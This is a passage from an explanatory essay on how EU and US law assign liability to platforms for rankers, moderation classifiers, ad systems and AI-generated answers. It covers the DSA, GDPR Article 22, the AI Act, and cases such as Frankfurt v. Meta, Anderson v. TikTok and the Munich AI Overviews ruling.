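Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. The Act defines recommender systems to include both suggesting and ordering items, so the rule applies to both the recommender and the ranker. A platform could probably comply by saying that predicted replies count for more than predicted likes, without publishing the weights. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38).

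None of this gives the photographer with few replies a right to a higher ranking. A shop that slips to the third page of a marketplace's results may have a slightly stronger case, because the Digital Markets Act bans the biggest "gatekeeper" companies from favouring their own products over rivals' in rankings. Such favouritism would be hard to prove. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, list fifteen objectives other than independent advice that can shape a platform's recommendations, and point out that sellers often can't tell whether a rival's prominence reflects relevance, payment or favouritism.

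The DSA also imposes duties that apply even when no single decision is wrong. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to children, and to examine their recommenders, moderation and ad selection as part of that work. The Commission's preliminary case against TikTok over rabbit holes relies on these articles. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok's main safeguard spreads out videos that are allowed but harmful in large amounts, while its risk rating drew on removals of videos that broke the rules. Removal figures don't measure whether teenagers still see several videos in a row on the same theme.

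### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Only human beings have this right, so the owner of the bicycle shop can use it if she trades under her own name, but a limited company can't.

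A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes it hard for a platform to avoid Article 22 by having one component produce a score and another component, or a person, make the decision. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in her protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score and the lender, which hadn't calculated it, couldn't have explained it.

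The same reasoning fits an upstream classifier quite well, especially one that scores people or accounts. The shop's fraud score of 0.91 led to a suspension because a rule acted on anything above 0.90, so the suspension drew very strongly on the score. If an outside supplier had produced the score, the supplier might owe the owner an explanation as well. Having a human review the score before the suspension would make a difference only if the reviewer actually made the decision. A platform could test whether its reviewers do so by hiding the system's verdict from half of them.

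The law treats the ad classifier's 0.08 differently because it had no influence on the suspension. The effect on the person also has to be serious. Losing an account that brings in most of a shop's customers probably qualifies, but having one holiday photo demoted almost certainly doesn't.

Demotion can qualify, however. X made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after he posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse material. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court treated the restriction as an automated decision that affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for his work.

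A later CJEU ruling affects what platforms need to keep on file. In February 2025 the court decided the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It said the company behind the check had to explain, in a form she could understand, how it had used her data. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This second kind of explanation is close to a component swap. The bicycle shop's owner, for example, would want to know that her score would have been 0.40 without the card match.

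In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed feeds in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The Board says it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content through a recommender is a decision under Article 22, notably where the consequences can be serious. The guidelines don't bind courts. A recommender that keeps showing diet videos to a girl with an eating disorder seems more likely to meet that test than one that puts a bridge post in ninth place. The Board also says that platforms shouldn't nudge users towards the profiled feed, and should stop collecting data to profile those who have switched it off.

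### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act imposes fairly few requirements on most of these components. It distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind Grok or Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and its provider has duties such as giving documentation to the companies that build on it. An AI system is the working product, and the duties attached to it depend mostly on its purpose. X's ranker is probably too specialised to be a general-purpose model, so the Act covers it only as part of a system.

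The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly through a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems, and it mentions automation bias. Feeds, moderation classifiers and ad approval aren't on the list. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to add the recommenders of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out.

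Parts of a platform can still be on the high-risk list. The list includes systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, so a recruitment tool in an ad system could be high-risk while the same company's tool for selling baby goods is not. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The 2023 experiment found that X's feed shifted some political opinions, but that effect would not make the feed high-risk unless it was intended to influence votes.

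The oversight duties aren't in force yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. For generators already on the market, the marking deadline was December 2, 2026. A scammer won't disclose that his video of a politician is fake, but the generator's mark could help the moderation classifier identify it, unless he removes the mark.

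### The Frankfurt judgment

From 2024, ads on Facebook and Instagram imitated Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and its founder, Thomas Kehl. They drew people into private chat groups that offered fake investments. In *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher* (Scheibchen, 2026), Kehl says that one victim lost about €50,000. Finanzfluss reported more than 1,000 ads from over 300 accounts, and nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone. According to *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* (Nicolas, 2026), identical or equivalent ads kept reappearing and some deletions took up to 62 days.

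Kehl and the company behind Finanzfluss sued Meta in the summer of 2025. The legal basis, which Schebitz (2026) sets out in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*, includes a company's right to protect its public standing and a person's rights over their name and image. The Frankfurt regional court ruled for the plaintiffs in a judgment dated September 16, 2026, and announced it the next day.

Meta's main defence was the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the DSA. Under this exemption, a company that stores users' content isn't liable for it if the company doesn't know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. Meta said it hadn't known about the individual ads. The court said Meta does more than store them, because its auction determines when ads appear and in what order, and its algorithms distribute users' posts. In the court's view, this gave Meta control over the content that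 a purely chronological service wouldn't have.

The court relied on a CJEU ruling from three months earlier. One of the cases involved Coyote, a French driving app that passes on users' warnings about roadside checks. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Information society services* (2026), a host must neither know about the information nor control it. A provider has control if it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order of priority to pass the information on. Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, expects the ruling to matter beyond these cases. The CJEU has since applied it in a case between the Italian communications regulator and Google, according to Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*.

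The Frankfurt court ordered Meta to stop publishing such ads and held it liable for future damage from the same or equivalent ones. Meta also has to disclose details of the ads and the revenue it made from them. According to Rijo, Meta could be fined up to €250,000 per ad if it ignores the order. The judgment wasn't final when the court announced it, and Meta could appeal to the higher regional court in Frankfurt. The Express Tribune's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta disagreed with the decision and was considering its next steps.

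### Does the judgment punish ranking?

Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, argues that treating ranking as a sign of knowledge would in effect require a platform to know about everything illegal on its service, because nobody there looks at each item before the algorithm places it. Johnson expects platforms to respond by ranking less, which would leave users with irrelevant ads and make it harder for small businesses to find customers, without deterring scammers. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* warns of a flood of claims over content that platforms can't realistically moderate.

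The DSA gives this objection some support. It regulates recommenders in detail, which would be odd if lawmakers had thought that almost any platform with a recommender loses the exemption. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the CJEU also said that recommending videos based on users' preferences wasn't enough to show that the platform had specific knowledge of illegal ones.

But Johnson's argument tends to conflate knowledge, the issue in the YouTube case, with control, the issue in the new rulings. RPC's *The hosting defence* notes that, under the new test, merely sorting and indexing content to make it easier to find isn't control, while ordering it in the service's own interests is. It's unclear where an ordinary feed falls, since it helps people find things and also keeps them looking at ads. Even if a platform loses the exemption, the claimant still has to show that it broke some other law,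 as Kehl did with his personality rights.

The court's argument is stronger for advertising. Meta reviews ads before they run, charges for placing them, and estimates how likely advertisers are to be fraudsters. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca stress that its warning systems detect much of the fraud that it leaves up (*Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*, 2026). It is hard to describe a company as a passive host if it suspects a scam and raises the price. A Warsaw court reached a similar result about Meta's ads because the company provides tools for targeting and optimising campaigns, according to a lawyer quoted in XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model*.

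Ordinary posts are harder, because nobody pays for them and they usually appear without review. The Frankfurt court's remarks about feeds go further than a dispute over ads required. The court may also have been able to reach much the same result on narrower grounds. heise online's *Doctor wins in court* reports that in an earlier case, about deepfakes of the doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen, the higher court in Frankfurt held that once Meta knows about one fake, it must actively look for similar ones. Kehl had reported hundreds of ads, and the same ones kept coming back.

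Operators of approval engines have a further duty when an ad contains personal data. Loschelder (2026) explains that a platform can be responsible under data protection law even if it doesn't know what a user has posted. In the leading case, from December 2025, somebody had used a Romanian marketplace to place an ad that falsely offered a woman's sexual services. The CJEU said the marketplace should have identified ads with such sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person in the ad or had her consent. It also said the marketplace could not rely on the hosting exemption as a defence.

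### Ranking in American courts

American platforms have two main defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars most claims that treat a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. The First Amendment protects the platform's own speech. The defence available for ranking therefore depends largely on whether it counts as publishing other people's content or as the platform's own speech, and courts disagree. Johnson notes that the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to settle how Section 230 applies to recommendations.

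A year later, in Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms moderate. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. X's ranking model, which learns from past behaviour with no hand-written features, is close to that description, although X's filters and weights reflect the company's own choices.

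Eight weeks after Moody, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used that ruling against a platform in Anderson v. TikTok. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died attempting the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, after TikTok recommended a video of it to her. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 can't protect it, because the law covers only content that others provide.

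Other courts have reached the opposite conclusion. In February 2025, in M.P. v. Meta, the federal appeals court in Richmond rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It held that sorting and arranging content is part of publishing it. That July, a divided New York appeals court dismissed families' claims against platforms over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It added that the claims would fail even if the feeds were the platforms' own speech, because the First Amendment would protect that speech.

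Claimants have done better by challenging a product's design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said that features such as endless scrolling had made her addicted as a child (covered in Leibniz-HBI's *Meta and Alphabet are liable for addictive design*). The jury awarded $6 million in total, and both companies said they would appeal. The judge had allowed the case to proceed despite Section 230 because it was about features and not particular videos. That distinction is a fine one, since any harm from endless scrolling also depends on there being content in the feed.

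The American case closest to the investment video is Andrew Forrest's lawsuit against Meta. Scammers had used the face of Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, in Facebook ads. He argued that Meta's advertising tools had helped shape the ads, which could make Meta partly their author. In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case and said that this argument raised a question of fact.

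### Text that the platform's own model writes

In Europe, the hosting exemption looks weakest for generated text, since no user provided it. On May 28, the regional court in Munich held that the summaries in Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content, not search results (LG München I, 2026). Google is therefore directly liable for false factual claims in them and can't rely on the DSA's exemptions for hosts or search engines. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) also describes the distinction between a summary and a link. A search engine that lists a page calling a publisher a fraud is in a different position from one that writes the accusation itself.

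The Munich reasoning also seems to cover Grok's public replies on X. It applies less clearly when a user supplies most of the words, for example by asking a model to correct the grammar of a defamatory post.

American law is less settled. Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. On a plain reading, a chatbot's operator is at least partly responsible for its answers. Others can argue that the model only rearranges material from users and websites. During the 2023 hearing on recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content, but his remark wasn't a ruling.

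Early cases have mostly ended on other grounds. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't suffered any damage. In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge said she wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled.

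### What a claimant has to prove

Courts rarely ask which component failed, because the claimant is suing a company. In Germany, a claim to stop an infringement doesn't require fault. Kehl had to show that the ads violated his rights and that Meta was responsible for spreading them, but nobody had to establish whether a classifier, a threshold or a ranker had let each ad through. In the Munich case, the false sentences were enough, without identifying the component that produced them.

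Damages are harder, since the claimant has to connect the wrongful conduct to the loss. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. Applied to one component at a time, this test has the same weakness as correcting components one at a time. In the invented case of the scam ad with 100,000 views, correcting either the classifier or the refusal threshold alone changes nothing, so each team could say its mistake made no difference. A claimant avoids the problem by accusing the company of running an inadequate fraud check, because the two faults then count as one failure.

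Suppose a court accepts only that the ranker was at fault. Correcting it would have prevented 60,000 of the 100,000 views. American civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, so a victim who knows nothing else about her own case could argue that there was a 60% chance she would never have seen the ad. Then every victim would win, including the 40% who would have seen it anyway. If the correction had prevented only 40,000 views, every victim would lose. Records of the auction that put the ad on her screen would be much better evidence of whether she would have seen it anyway.

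The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the woman's harm, a standard that allows for other causes. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, but didn't have to divide Meta's share among its recommender, notifications and endless scroll.

A scam victim suing a platform faces an extra difficulty because a criminal directly caused her loss. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by recommending Islamic State videos, since their algorithms treated those videos like any other content. Meta could find that argument harder to make because its penalty bids treat likely scammers differently from other advertisers and keep them in the auction.

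In the United States, the component also matters because it can determine whether Section 230 blocks the claim. Courts will usually treat a complaint that Meta failed to remove the investment ad as a complaint about publishing. The outcome of a complaint about the ranker may depend on which court hears it, and a complaint about a video made by Meta's own generative tool probably has a better chance. Claimants therefore have reason to name a component before they have seen any of the company's records.

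European law does more to help claimants with proof. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a claimant has to show a violation, damage and a link between them. A company involved in the processing is then liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link too hard to prove in full, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

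The Directive wouldn't help the woman who lost her savings, because it covers injury, property and data but not purely financial loss. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a teenager made ill by a feed might have a claim if a court accepts that the defect was in the software and not in the videos. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made ordinary negligence claims easier to prove.

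Identifying the component at fault matters most when several companies have to split the compensation. Under the GDPR, a victim can recover the full amount from any company responsible for the damage, and that company can then claim the others' shares. A company cannot count on avoiding liability because it used a supplier. In *Trust is not enough*, Pemsel (2026) describes a German Supreme Court case about a retailer whose unlawful ads Google had placed on other websites, and says that the ruling tightened liability. A platform that pays for a mistake in a supplier's fraud score will need to show which version of the model produced the score and what the supplier promised about it in the contract if it wants to claim the supplier's share.
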